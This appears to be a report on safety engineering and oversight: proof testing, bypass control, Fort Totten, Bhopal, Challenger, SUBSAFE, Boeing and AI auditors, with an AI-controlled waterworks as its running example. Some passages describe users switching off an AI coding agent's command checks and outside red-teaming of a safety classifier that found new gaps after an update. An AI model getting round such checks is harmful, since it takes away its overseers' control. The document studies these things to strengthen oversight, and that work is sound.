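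| Nuclear reactor | Ends the chain reaction, but the fuel still gives off heat | Keep the fuel cool |
| Airliner in flight | Nothing, because it cannot stop in the air | Fly and land it |

A safe stop is a good fallback for most AI agents that work on files. But an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because its fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling. The annual operating test for US reactor operators draws on a list of tasks that includes removing heat after a shutdown.

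Some medical care also cannot be stopped safely. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy, but a surgeon cannot leave an operation half finished. If a ventilator stops, a patient who cannot breathe unaided needs another one or someone to pump air by hand. Similarly, a self-driving car that brakes to a halt in its lane on a fast road may cause a collision.

Someone also has to restart the system after a stop, and this can be the most dangerous part of the job, as it was at Shell's Moerdijk plant. If a plant stops only once every few years, its staff get almost no practice at restarting it during normal work, so they need to rehearse it.

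The waterworks can stop releasing water for some hours before its storage runs low. If engineers can switch back to the old controller within that time, the operators need only enough skill to check that it is treating the water properly. If a flood has made the old controller's settings useless as well, the operators must choose the doses themselves before the tanks run dry. A larger storage tank would give them more time to work out the doses or bring in a chemist from another town.

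## Testing automatic limits and controlling bypasses

When the waterworks' operators practise choosing chlorine doses, the automatic limits stay on in case someone makes a dangerous mistake. The town relies on the same limits every day. If a limit fails silently, people may not notice until it is needed, so someone has to test it. Someone also has to control who can switch it off.

### How often to test

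One of the works' limits is an overdose cut-off, which shuts the chemical line if the chlorine dose reaches the upper cap. Staff notice at once if it shuts the line for no reason, but if its valve jams open, they notice nothing until there is an overdose. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of such a hidden failure keeps growing until someone finds and repairs it. A proof test is a periodic test for such failures.

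Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and the staff test the cut-off every T hours and repair any fault immediately. At t hours after a test, the chance that the cut-off has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. An overdose could come at any point in between, so the chance that the cut-off fails when needed is the average height of the line, which is half its final height:

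average probability of failure on demand = λT / 2

With two hidden failures per million hours and 8,760 hours in a year, the cut-off performs as follows.

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.0007 | 1,370 times |
| One year | 0.009 | 114 times |
| Five years | 0.044 | 23 times |

A manager who postpones the yearly test to every fifth year therefore turns a SIL 2 safeguard into a SIL 1 safeguard without changing the equipment. This can happen by accident: Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, warn that the test interval in a plant's maintenance system sometimes conflicts with the one assumed in its safety calculation.

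A long run of successful tests is a poor reason to test less often. Using the same failure rate, Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that a device tested yearly would pass about 56 tests, on average, before its first failure. A plant with 25 such devices would find a failure about every two years, so it can learn much more by pooling their records.

The formula also assumes that the test reveals every hidden failure. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve that staff can test fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With HSE's illustrative failure rates, the valve's average probability of failure on demand is 0.032. If staff also move the valve part of the way every three months, they discover some faults sooner, and the probability falls to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would not reduce it below 0.014, because they cannot show whether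 the valve closes completely.

In general, if frequent tests at interval T₁ reveal a share s of the failures and only a full test at interval T₂ reveals the rest, the average, as Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give it, is

sλT₁/2 + (1 − s)λT₂/2

At the works, a technician could feed a false high reading into the cut-off's electronics and check that the valve closes. This would test the electronics and the valve but not the meter. To test all three, the technician could run the dosing pump above the cap, with the chemical diverted to a waste tank, and check that the flow stops.

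Spare sensors don't remove the need for good tests either. The works' outlet valve closes when two of three sensors read low. Lundteigen and Rausand analyse a similar arrangement in which a tenth of sensor failures affect all three sensors at once. These shared failures account for nearly nine-tenths of the group's chance of failing. A technician could cause one by miscalibrating all three sensors.

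### The Fort Totten collision

On 22 June 2009 a train on Washington's Metrorail ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people and sending 52 to hospital. The accident ended automatic driving on the system for 15 years. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the collision to a safeguard that technicians had tested days before.

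Metrorail keeps trains apart by sending each one a maximum speed, so it has to detect where the trains are. The track is divided into about 3,000 sections, each with a transmitter that sends a coded signal into the rails at one end and a receiver that picks it up at the other. If the signal arrives, the system treats the section as empty. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire also stops the signal, so the designers expected a fault to halt trains needlessly rather than hide a train.

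They had not considered a fault that imitated the signal. In one section north of Fort Totten, the transmitter's amplifier produced stray pulses. These travelled through the metal equipment racks to the receiver, which accepted them as the signal from the rails. The system then treated the section as empty even when a train was in it.

For five days almost every train passed through the section undetected. The system sends speed commands only to trains it detects, so each train lost its command and began to slow, but coasted into the next section, where the system detected it again. On 22 June a train entered at about 25 miles an hour, well below the permitted 45, because of congestion ahead. It stopped with its whole length inside the 738-foot section. Its operator assumed that the system was keeping him back from the train in front. The train behind him, which was running automatically,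 had also stopped but then received a command to travel at 55 miles an hour. Its operator could have seen part of the stopped train from 1,180 feet away, but all of it only from 470 feet. Investigators found her emergency brake button pressed in.

WMATA, which runs Metrorail, had received a warning four years earlier. In June 2005, two operators near Rosslyn station noticed that their automatic trains were not slowing for a stopped train ahead. They braked by hand and stopped about 50 feet and 20 feet short of it. An engineer learned of this only because he overheard a conversation. He and his colleagues found that the track section could detect a train at its ends but not in the middle. Records later showed that it had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988.

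WMATA's usual test could easily miss this fault. Technicians simulated a train by laying an electrical connection, called a shunt, across the rails, but they were required to do this only near one end of the section. After the Rosslyn incident, WMATA issued a bulletin requiring a second shunt in the middle. Its engineers also wrote software to search past records for trains that had disappeared from detection, and recommended running it monthly.

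Neither measure lasted. WMATA could not produce any records of the monthly searches. After the collision, investigators interviewed five technicians and one supervisor. None of them knew about the 2005 bulletin, although all of them had been working at WMATA when it issued the bulletin. Staff had to sign for bulletins, but WMATA kept the signatures for only two years and did not check whether anyone had changed how they tested.

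On 17 June 2009, five days before the collision, a crew finished replacing the part that fed the signal into the rails of the section near Fort Totten. To make the circuit work, they had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent, which made the stray pulses strong enough to be mistaken for the real signal. The circuit began to flicker between "occupied" and "vacant". The crew leader said that her crew had tested it with shunts at three points. The NTSB doubted that one of these was in the middle, because the circuit consistently failed there when the NTSB tested it. The crew watched two trains go by, reported the flickering and went off duty. The leader believed the system had detected the first train, but the recorded data show that it had not.

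The control centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. Within about a day, a maintenance crew unaware of the work order tested the section with one shunt near the end, and the section passed. The crew saw the flickering too, but it stopped while they were investigating, and they did not report it.

Controllers had little chance of noticing the problem. Each week their system generated about 5,000 alarms for sections that wrongly registered as occupied and about 3,000 for sections that wrongly registered as vacant, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. WMATA had classed these alarms as minor, so the software deleted any that nobody acknowledged within a minute. About 100 circuits, or 3 per cent of the total, caused most of the alarms. Repairing those circuits would have made the remaining alarms much easier to take seriously.

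In late 2009, WMATA used a new procedure to test 1,482 circuits for stray pulses. It found pulses confined to the transmitter in 208 circuits and pulses that also reached the receiver, as at Fort Totten, in another 82. In eight of those 82, the pulses were strong enough for WMATA to require a correction. All 82 circuits used only the original manufacturer's parts, which is one reason the NTSB ruled out the newly installed part, from a different supplier, as the cause. The NTSB recommended removing all equipment of this generation. It also recommended testing for stray pulses periodically, because WMATA planned to use the new procedure only when someone ordered it.

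A proof test has to reproduce the situation in which the limit must act. Here that meant a train in the middle of the section, so testing more often with a shunt near one end would not have prevented the collision. Staff also need to know what to do with an odd result. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), WMATA was adding a warning that technicians could not certify a flickering circuit until they had found and corrected the cause.

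### Controlling bypasses

Staff sometimes need to disable a limit to test or repair it, or to start a process. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives the example of a pump's low-flow safeguard, which staff may have to bypass during start-up. At the works, nobody may raise the cut-off's setting, but technicians must bypass the cut-off to repair the meter.

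If staff bypass the cut-off for 2 per cent of the year, or about 175 hours, without a substitute, they add about 0.02 to its average probability of failure on demand, more than twice the contribution of the device's own failures under yearly testing. With the total at about 0.029, the cut-off reduces the risk by a factor of only 35, instead of 114. Testing it every month would offset less than half of the increase from bypasses. The danger during a bypass is also greater than the average indicates, because a bypassed cut-off is certain not to work, and mistakes are more likely than usual during repairs and start-ups.

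The works can also use this calculation to set a limit on bypass time. If its safety case requires the cut-off to reduce the risk by a factor of 100, the total may not exceed 0.01. With yearly testing, about 0.0012 of that is left for bypasses, which is about 11 hours of unprotected bypass a year.

IEC 61511, the process industries' counterpart to IEC 61508, sets rules for bypasses. Passages reproduced by the equipment maker Schneider Electric allow a plant to keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must also know how long the bypass may last. The trade website Instrumentation Tools quotes a further requirement to authorise, indicate and log every bypass. The works could apply these rules to its cut-off as follows.

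| Question | Rule at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Who may authorise a bypass? | A technician requests it, the shift supervisor agrees that conditions are suitable, and a safety engineer checks what else it would disable |
| For how long? | Up to four hours, after which only the chief chemist can extend it |
| What replaces the limit? | The AI controller loses control of the dosing pump, and staff treat a closed tank by hand from a container too small to hold a dangerous dose |
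| How do staff log it? | They record the reason, names, start, planned end and replacement measures, and a light stays on in the control room |
| How does it end? | A second technician tests the cut-off before the controller regains the pump |
| Who reviews the open list? | Both shifts at every handover, and the chief chemist every week |

The division of authority resembles the one in Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override*, which lets only plant management approve very risky or unusually long bypasses. AIChE also recommends locks and passwords, so that every bypass leaves a trace, and enough spare equipment to repair one device without disabling the whole safeguard. The authorisation rule has to cover more than interlocks, and *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), a one-page card from the British Fluid Power Association, also applies it to disabling alarms and safety-critical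 monitoring equipment.

The replacement measure matters most. Asking an operator to watch the dose is the easiest choice, but if operators caught half of all overdoses, 0.01 of the 0.02 that the bypass adds would remain. Even with the maximum credit usually given to a person, 0.002 would remain, which exceeds the works' budget. The small container is better because it limits the dose whether or not anyone is paying attention.

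### Several safeguards out at once

Someone also has to review the list of open bypasses as a whole, since staff can have a sensible reason for each one and still leave no protection against a hazard. This happened at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid, and set off a reaction that heated the tank until gas escaped over the city. The official immediate death toll was 2,259, and later deaths are estimated at many thousands more.

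The plant had several safeguards against such a release. A refrigeration system was meant to keep the liquid cold enough to slow any reaction, but it had been shut down for months. A scrubber was meant to neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda, but it was on standby. A flare tower was meant to burn any gas that got past the scrubber, but workers had disconnected it to replace a corroded pipe. The tank was still full, but the plant had stopped making methyl isocyanate some weeks earlier, which may have made these safeguards seem less urgent.

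The cause of the leak is still disputed. Union Carbide has maintained that a worker deliberately let the water in, while others blame the washing of nearby pipes. Working safeguards might not have prevented the disaster, because the scrubber and the flare were not designed for such a violent release. But refrigeration would at least have slowed the reaction and given the staff more time.

Safety calculations can miss such a combination. If three safeguards are each out of service 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three are out only 0.1 per cent of the time. But a single decision to save money, or to treat a plant as idle, can disable all three. Before anyone approves a bypass at the works, the safety engineer should check whether every other safeguard against the same hazard is working. If the low-chlorine sensors are under repair, for example, nobody should disable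 the outlet valve's automatic closure as well, even for an hour.

### When users switch off the checks

Users of AI agents can often bypass a check without asking anyone. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written their own rules to let the agent run certain commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent had rules almost as broad, such as one that allows any Python program. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so such a rule allows more than it may seem to.

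The company does not make clear whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all these users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all these users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did. At some point, 62 per cent of users had switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again", and 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

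These figures describe one product, and Anthropic published them to support its move to auto mode. Some users may have had good reason to switch the checks off, for instance if the agent was working on a disposable copy of their files. Switching them off may also have removed little protection, since the paid testers caught so few dangerous commands.

Old bypasses can do more harm once a better check replaces a weaker one. A rule that lets every Python program skip a weak manual prompt would also let those programs skip the much stronger classifier. Anthropic therefore made auto mode ignore the broadest rules. It did not delete them, so they take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. An organisation that installs a stronger limit should look for exceptions people made to the old one and delete those no longer needed.

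People tend to bypass a limit that often interrupts them and seldom seems to help. One company, Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant requests for permission were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Banning bypasses without fixing the limit may only lead people to hide their bypasses. Making narrow exceptions easier to get than broad ones is more useful. For example, a programmer could let the agent run one project's tests for a week, but would need an administrator's approval for a rule that allowed every Python program. At the works, a rule could require engineers to find out why a limit had been bypassed three times in a month and to repair or redesign the limit.

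### Reviewing changes to rules and models

A permanent change to a limit needs more review than a bypass because it has no end date to prompt another review. Hauge and Lundteigen recommend an impact analysis for every proposed modification, to decide whether to make it and how it would affect the safety system. Some changes require engineers to revisit the original hazard analysis. Software changes always count as modifications, however small they seem. The engineers may also find that they can solve the problem without changing the limit, through a better procedure, more frequent tests or training.

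At the works, anyone proposing a new setting would start from the written record of the old one and state which of its assumptions no longer hold. A second engineer would then test the changed limit against a list of commands it must block and a list of commands it must allow. Replacing a part should trigger the same tests, since the Fort Totten fault became dangerous after a routine replacement.

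If the limit is an AI model, an update can improve it overall and still create new gaps. Anthropic had an outside company, Apollo Research, attack its classifier, and then strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had succeeded. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Reviewers who tested only the old failures would have missed these new ones. Reviewers should rerun every earlier test, and keep some tests secret from the people who adjust the model.

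A new version of the AI controller can also make an unchanged limit inadequate. Suppose the old version tried to give a dangerous dose once every ten years. With yearly tests, the cut-off would let one through about every 1,140 years. If the new version tries once a year, the cut-off would let one through about every 114 years. The works would also have to test the cut-off more often, because HSE advises testing a safeguard much more often than it has to act. Otherwise an overdose may reveal a failed cut-off before a test does. Staff should therefore log every time the cut-off acts, and go back to the old version of the controller if the cut-off acts more often after an update.

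## Keeping independent authority, money and expertise in place

The waterworks' proof tests, practice shifts and planted errors cost money and produce no water. If a manager drops one, the taps run as usual the next day, so over several years managers can dismantle a good system of oversight without ever deciding to. To prevent this, the waterworks needs people with the power to stop the plant, a budget that the plant's managers cannot cut, and enough expertise to recognise when something is wrong.

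### How organisations drift

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the engineer Jens Rasmussen described everyday work as moving around inside three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can manage, and crossing the third can lead to an accident. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures tend to push the work towards the accident boundary.

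People notice when money runs short or the workload gets too heavy, but they often cannot see how close they are to an accident. Extra safeguards make the danger harder to see, because if someone neglects one, the others still work and nothing happens. At the works, the operations manager might halve the practice shifts in the same year the maintenance manager postpones the test of the overdose cut-off. Each may think the change is safe because of the safeguard the other is weakening. Rasmussen did not expect safety campaigns to help for long, since the pressure to cut costs and effort never stops. He wanted organisations to make the accident boundary visible and teach people to recognise it.

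In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept warning signs. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The designers had expected the gas never to damage these rings, but engineers found damage as early as the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the joint still had a good safety margin. When more damage appeared on later flights, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

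Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and documented their decisions, so she rejected the common view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold stiffens rubber. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

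### Recognising drift before an accident

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone who searches an organisation's files after an accident will find shortcuts and relaxed rules, but they would probably find the same in organisations that never have an accident, whose files nobody searches. Some relaxed rules are also improvements. A story of drift pieced together after an accident is therefore weak evidence that drift caused it.

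Some of the Challenger evidence is better because someone who did not know what was coming could have seen it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damaged rings on all four earlier flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. Seven of the 24 flights therefore had damaged rings, and only 35 of the 10,626 possible sets of four flights are drawn entirely from those seven. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights had damage would have been about one in 300.

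An investigator who tries enough patterns will eventually find one that looks this unlikely. But Thiokol's engineers had suspected the cold before the launch, and they had the records of the earlier flights. The charts they presented the evening before left out most of the flights without damage, which made the effect of temperature hard to see.

The works can look for drift by setting limits while everything is going well and counting how often it breaches them. It already limits unprotected bypass to 11 hours a year, and requires a yearly test of the cut-off and a catch rate of at least 80 per cent. A proposal to relax a limit after the works has breached it is a warning sign. Nobody knows how well such counts predict accidents, but they can also show that an organisation is not drifting, which a search through the files after an accident hardly ever does.

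### The US Navy's submarine safety programme

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme has kept up strict safety checks for more than 60 years, with one serious lapse that the Navy found for itself. The programme covers whether a submarine's hull and pipes keep the sea out and whether the submarine can recover if they fail, but it does not govern automation. According to *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards* (Schaffer, 2015), the Navy created a separate certification programme when submarines acquired computerised steering, with requirements dating from 2004. SUBSAFE is relevant here because of how it protects the people who do the checking.

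The programme began after USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and salt spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

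Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this kind. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that testing did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. The Navy had evidence of the danger before Thresher sailed, but had put the schedule ahead of the tests.

Under SUBSAFE, a programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule, but only a separate technical authority can waive a safety requirement. A third group, the safety and quality office, audits the work. To certify a submarine, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior officer with the other two groups in the room, and any of the three can halt the process until they have settled a problem. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report*, from a 2002 study of the programme, found it relatively immune to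 budget pressure because there could be no submarine without certification.

All three groups belonged to the same naval command. At the time of NASA's study, the safety office and the managers of submarines in service even reported to the same officer. The groups' independence came more from fixed powers that everyone knew about than from organizational separation.

Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as signed records of welds and pressure tests. Work without a record does not count toward certification, however well someone did it. Auditors examine each new submarine before its sea trials and again after a major overhaul. They also audit shipyards, engineering offices and the command's own headquarters. NASA found that workers at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine were not punished for honest mistakes but could be disciplined for hiding them.

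Everyone from new workers to three-star admirals takes yearly training and has to pass an exam. Sullivan described a session in which staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety* (McKnight, 2019) reports a later lecture in which he gave a reason for this repetition. After a couple of generations of managers, he said, nobody in charge has lived through the disaster that led to the rules.

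The Navy's discipline had slipped within about 20 years. In 1984 the command ordered a review of the whole programme, and in September 1985 it set up the independent safety and quality office. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several components failed. A group of senior engineers then spent two years examining the programme, and the loss of Challenger made their work more urgent. They found that past success had made people complacent and that staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had not lost a certified submarine, so these findings were not the product of hindsight after an accident, but nobody can know whether a loss would have followed.

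Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has since lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. McKnight reported in 2019 that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine. By the rule of three, 56 years without a loss puts the underlying rate below about one every 19 years, so the improvement is not just luck. But submarine design improved in other ways after 1963, and the Navy has no comparable fleet without SUBSAFE. The record is therefore good evidence for the programme and the better designs together, but it cannot show how much the training or the audits contribute on their own.

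An organisation can also manage safety without a separate safety office. NASA (2003) found that the Navy's reactor organisation has none. The same people are responsible for both the reactors and their safety, and every relevant technical manager has to agree to a critical decision. If nobody objects, managers have a duty to seek out opposing views. This arrangement depends heavily on recruiting and keeping very good engineers, so most organisations would find it difficult to copy.

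The submarine command struggled to keep its engineers. In the early 1990s, submarine production fell from five a year to one every two years, and by 1998 the command was losing about 750 engineers annually. It got permission to hire more graduates than it had posts for, so that experienced staff could train them before retiring. By 2002 it had hired 1,000 engineers but had only 300 more than before, because the rest had replaced people who left. In 2003, Sullivan told Congress he still worried about having enough people to check the work properly.

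Without expertise, auditors may not notice that a requirement has weakened. Schaffer describes a 1987 military specification for submarine pipe that relied partly on a commercial standard. Over the years, the commercial standard made some tests optional and dropped others. The Navy still required these tests, but distributors stopped doing some of them, and the Navy's own inspectors misread the change and accepted the pipe. Shipyards then installed it in critical systems.

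### Forged test results at the Bradken foundry

A signed test record proves little if the signer falsified the results. Elaine Thomas, director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for 32 years. The foundry, which Bradken acquired in 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) summarises the court record. Thomas falsified results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of the castings Bradken made for the Navy, and her fraud affected 30 submarines. She pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

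Johnson (2020), in *Feds*, reported that the court documents did not allege that any submarine part had failed. Many of the tests measured toughness at −100°F (−73°C), and Thomas told investigators that she may have changed the results because she considered that temperature "a stupid requirement". Like the shuttle engineers, she had decided she could do without part of a safety margin. But she hid the failed tests, while the engineers had argued their case openly so that others could challenge it.

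An auditor who checks only that every casting has a signed record will not catch a forged record. In a presentation two years before the discovery, Schaffer named fraud as a threat to the programme. Schaffer also said that firms working aboard submarines needed the Navy's authorisation and an audit every two years. Suppliers of new material were exempt because the Navy relied on its purchasing process to control them. The Navy had a separate programme of supplier audits, but NASA described it as focusing mainly on suppliers' process controls.

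Repeating some of the tests at another laboratory could have exposed the fraud early. Bradken made roughly 480 productions of steel for the Navy in 32 years, or 15 a year, and about half had false results. If the Navy had retested one random production a year, the chance of finding no false results in five years would have been 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. This assumes that Thomas falsified results at a steady rate and that the bad steel would have clearly failed a second test.

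Comparing records from two sources can also expose falsification. In an earlier case that Schaffer describes, a request for the same material record went to both a distributor and the mill that made the metal. The two copies did not match, and investigators uncovered widespread forgery by the distributor. At Bradken, the evidence was already in the company's internal records, which investigators later compared with the results Thomas had certified.

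The fraud came to light in 2017, when a metallurgist training to succeed Thomas noticed suspicious results. Many banks require staff in sensitive posts to take two consecutive weeks of leave, partly so that whoever covers for them may notice a fraud. A similar rule might have ended Thomas's fraud decades earlier.

Bradken reported the discrepancies to the Navy but then misleadingly suggested that they did not come from fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). The government also alleged that the company's internal controls were inadequate, according to the department's *Bradken Inc. Pays $10.8 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk.

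The Navy can still claim never to have lost a certified submarine, but this case shows that its record is weak evidence that the certificates are accurate. For decades, submarines sailed with steel that did not meet the requirements, and no accident revealed it. At the waterworks, an outside laboratory should sometimes collect and test its own samples, because the works could otherwise choose which bottles to send.

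### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA relied on Boeing for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. MCAS, the automatic function behind the aircraft's two crashes, moved the horizontal tail. In the original design, it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when the wing met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was under high load. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could act without a high load and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time. After that, one faulty angle sensor could activate it repeatedly.

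Boeing's safety analysis relied on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail. In a 2019 safety recommendation, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail but had not simulated the failed sensor. Pilots with a failed sensor also faced a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. According to a 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

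Commercial pressure pushed in the direction Rasmussen described. The House report found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the new model. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the expansion of MCAS. The FAA staff they deceived were deciding what training pilots needed, and MCAS did not appear in the training requirements or the pilots' manuals.

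US law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The US transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, leaving Boeing's own employees to give approvals on which the company's schedule depended.

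Delegation does not explain everything, because a regulator with full authority and the right figures can still decide to wait. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA had reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

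The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation altogether would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Congress instead kept delegation and tightened the rules in 2020. The FAA must now review the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. The law also introduced penalties for managers who interfere with employees doing delegated approval work. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganised approval unit still left opportunities for retaliation.

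The FAA still delegates authority to Boeing in 2026, having renewed it for three years from June 2025. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of that work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA can compare the results from the weeks when it inspects aircraft itself with Boeing's.

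### What independence costs in Washington

The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, which held up the expansion of automatic train operation in 2025, is separate from the organisation it oversees. At the time of the Fort Totten collision, a committee formed by the transport departments of Washington, Maryland and Virginia was responsible for overseeing Metrorail's safety. The NTSB named the committee's ineffective oversight and lack of authority as contributing factors to the collision. In 2012 Congress required such bodies to be legally and financially independent of the railways they oversee, and the new commission took over in 2019.

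The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Annual Report on WMSC Operations* (2026) gives its budget as about $7.3 million for the year to June 2025 and $7.53 million for the next. Most of this pays staff. The first figure works out to about 53 cents for each of the trains' roughly 13.8 million station stops a year. Federal grants cover part of the budget, and Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia share the rest equally, so WMATA, which runs Metrorail, cannot cut the commission's funding. But the same three governments also fund WMATA, so they bear some of the cost when the commission delays a project or closes part of the service.

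The commission can suspend service, remove equipment or staff from duty, impose fines and direct WMATA to spend money on safety. If the commission selects a project for detailed review, WMATA needs its agreement before using the new system. Using these powers can disrupt passengers' travel. After a derailment in October 2021, the commission ordered all 7000-series railcars, about 60 per cent of the fleet, out of service, and passengers had longer waits for months.

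Its inspectors can also check the records behind a certificate. In July 2025 they visited the building where WMATA kept the only copies, on paper, of the training records for staff who protect track crews. WMATA then found that 192 of its 1,246 staff at the highest qualification level (15 per cent) had certificates that did not meet its own written requirements. It retrained and retested all of them.

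All this depends on access to information. In February 2024 the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission asked WMATA for documents for an audit of its programmes on staff health and fitness for duty, which include drug and alcohol testing. WMATA had complied with all 21 earlier audits, according to the commission's *Audit of Fitness for Duty and Occupational Health Programs* (2025), but it refused most of this request and disputed the commission's authority in this area. The commission issued a subpoena in April 2024 and went to federal court that October. A magistrate judge ruled in its favour in December 2025. WMATA objected, and the order was put on hold until a district judge could decide. By March 2026 the audit had still not begun.

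The commission has had less trouble where it can read the data itself, and it insists on keeping direct access to the database of a new system that automatically inspects train wheels. An organisation that appoints an outside overseer should arrange this access before the overseer needs it. At the works, the town's health officer could have a permanent login to the AI controller's records, and the controller's permit could lapse automatically if the works withheld any record for more than a week. The works would then have a reason to settle a dispute quickly, whereas WMATA kept running trains throughout its court case.

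### Outside auditors for AI companies

The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement an accord that President Trump signed in September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes in *What's In A Name?* as voluntary commitments.

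| | Who sets the requirements? | Who pays the checkers? | Can the checkers stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | The Navy's technical authority | The Navy | Yes, by withholding certification |
| Boeing's delegated approvals | The FAA | Boeing | They can withhold an approval, and the FAA can ground the aircraft |
| Metrorail | Federal rules and the commission's own | Federal and local governments | Yes, by suspending service or refusing a new system |
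| AI companies under the accord | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | The companies | Only if the companies agree to it |

The accord most resembles the delegation to Boeing, since in both cases companies choose and pay the people who check them. The Boeing employees who do the checking, however, work under a regulator that can take away their authority. The AI companies' auditors will be in place a month before the minimum standards are due. Until they have fixed requirements like those SUBSAFE's auditors use, they may have to judge each company mostly by its own rules.

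*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust. Independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. For a random group of factories, the experimenters assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and their factories cut pollution.

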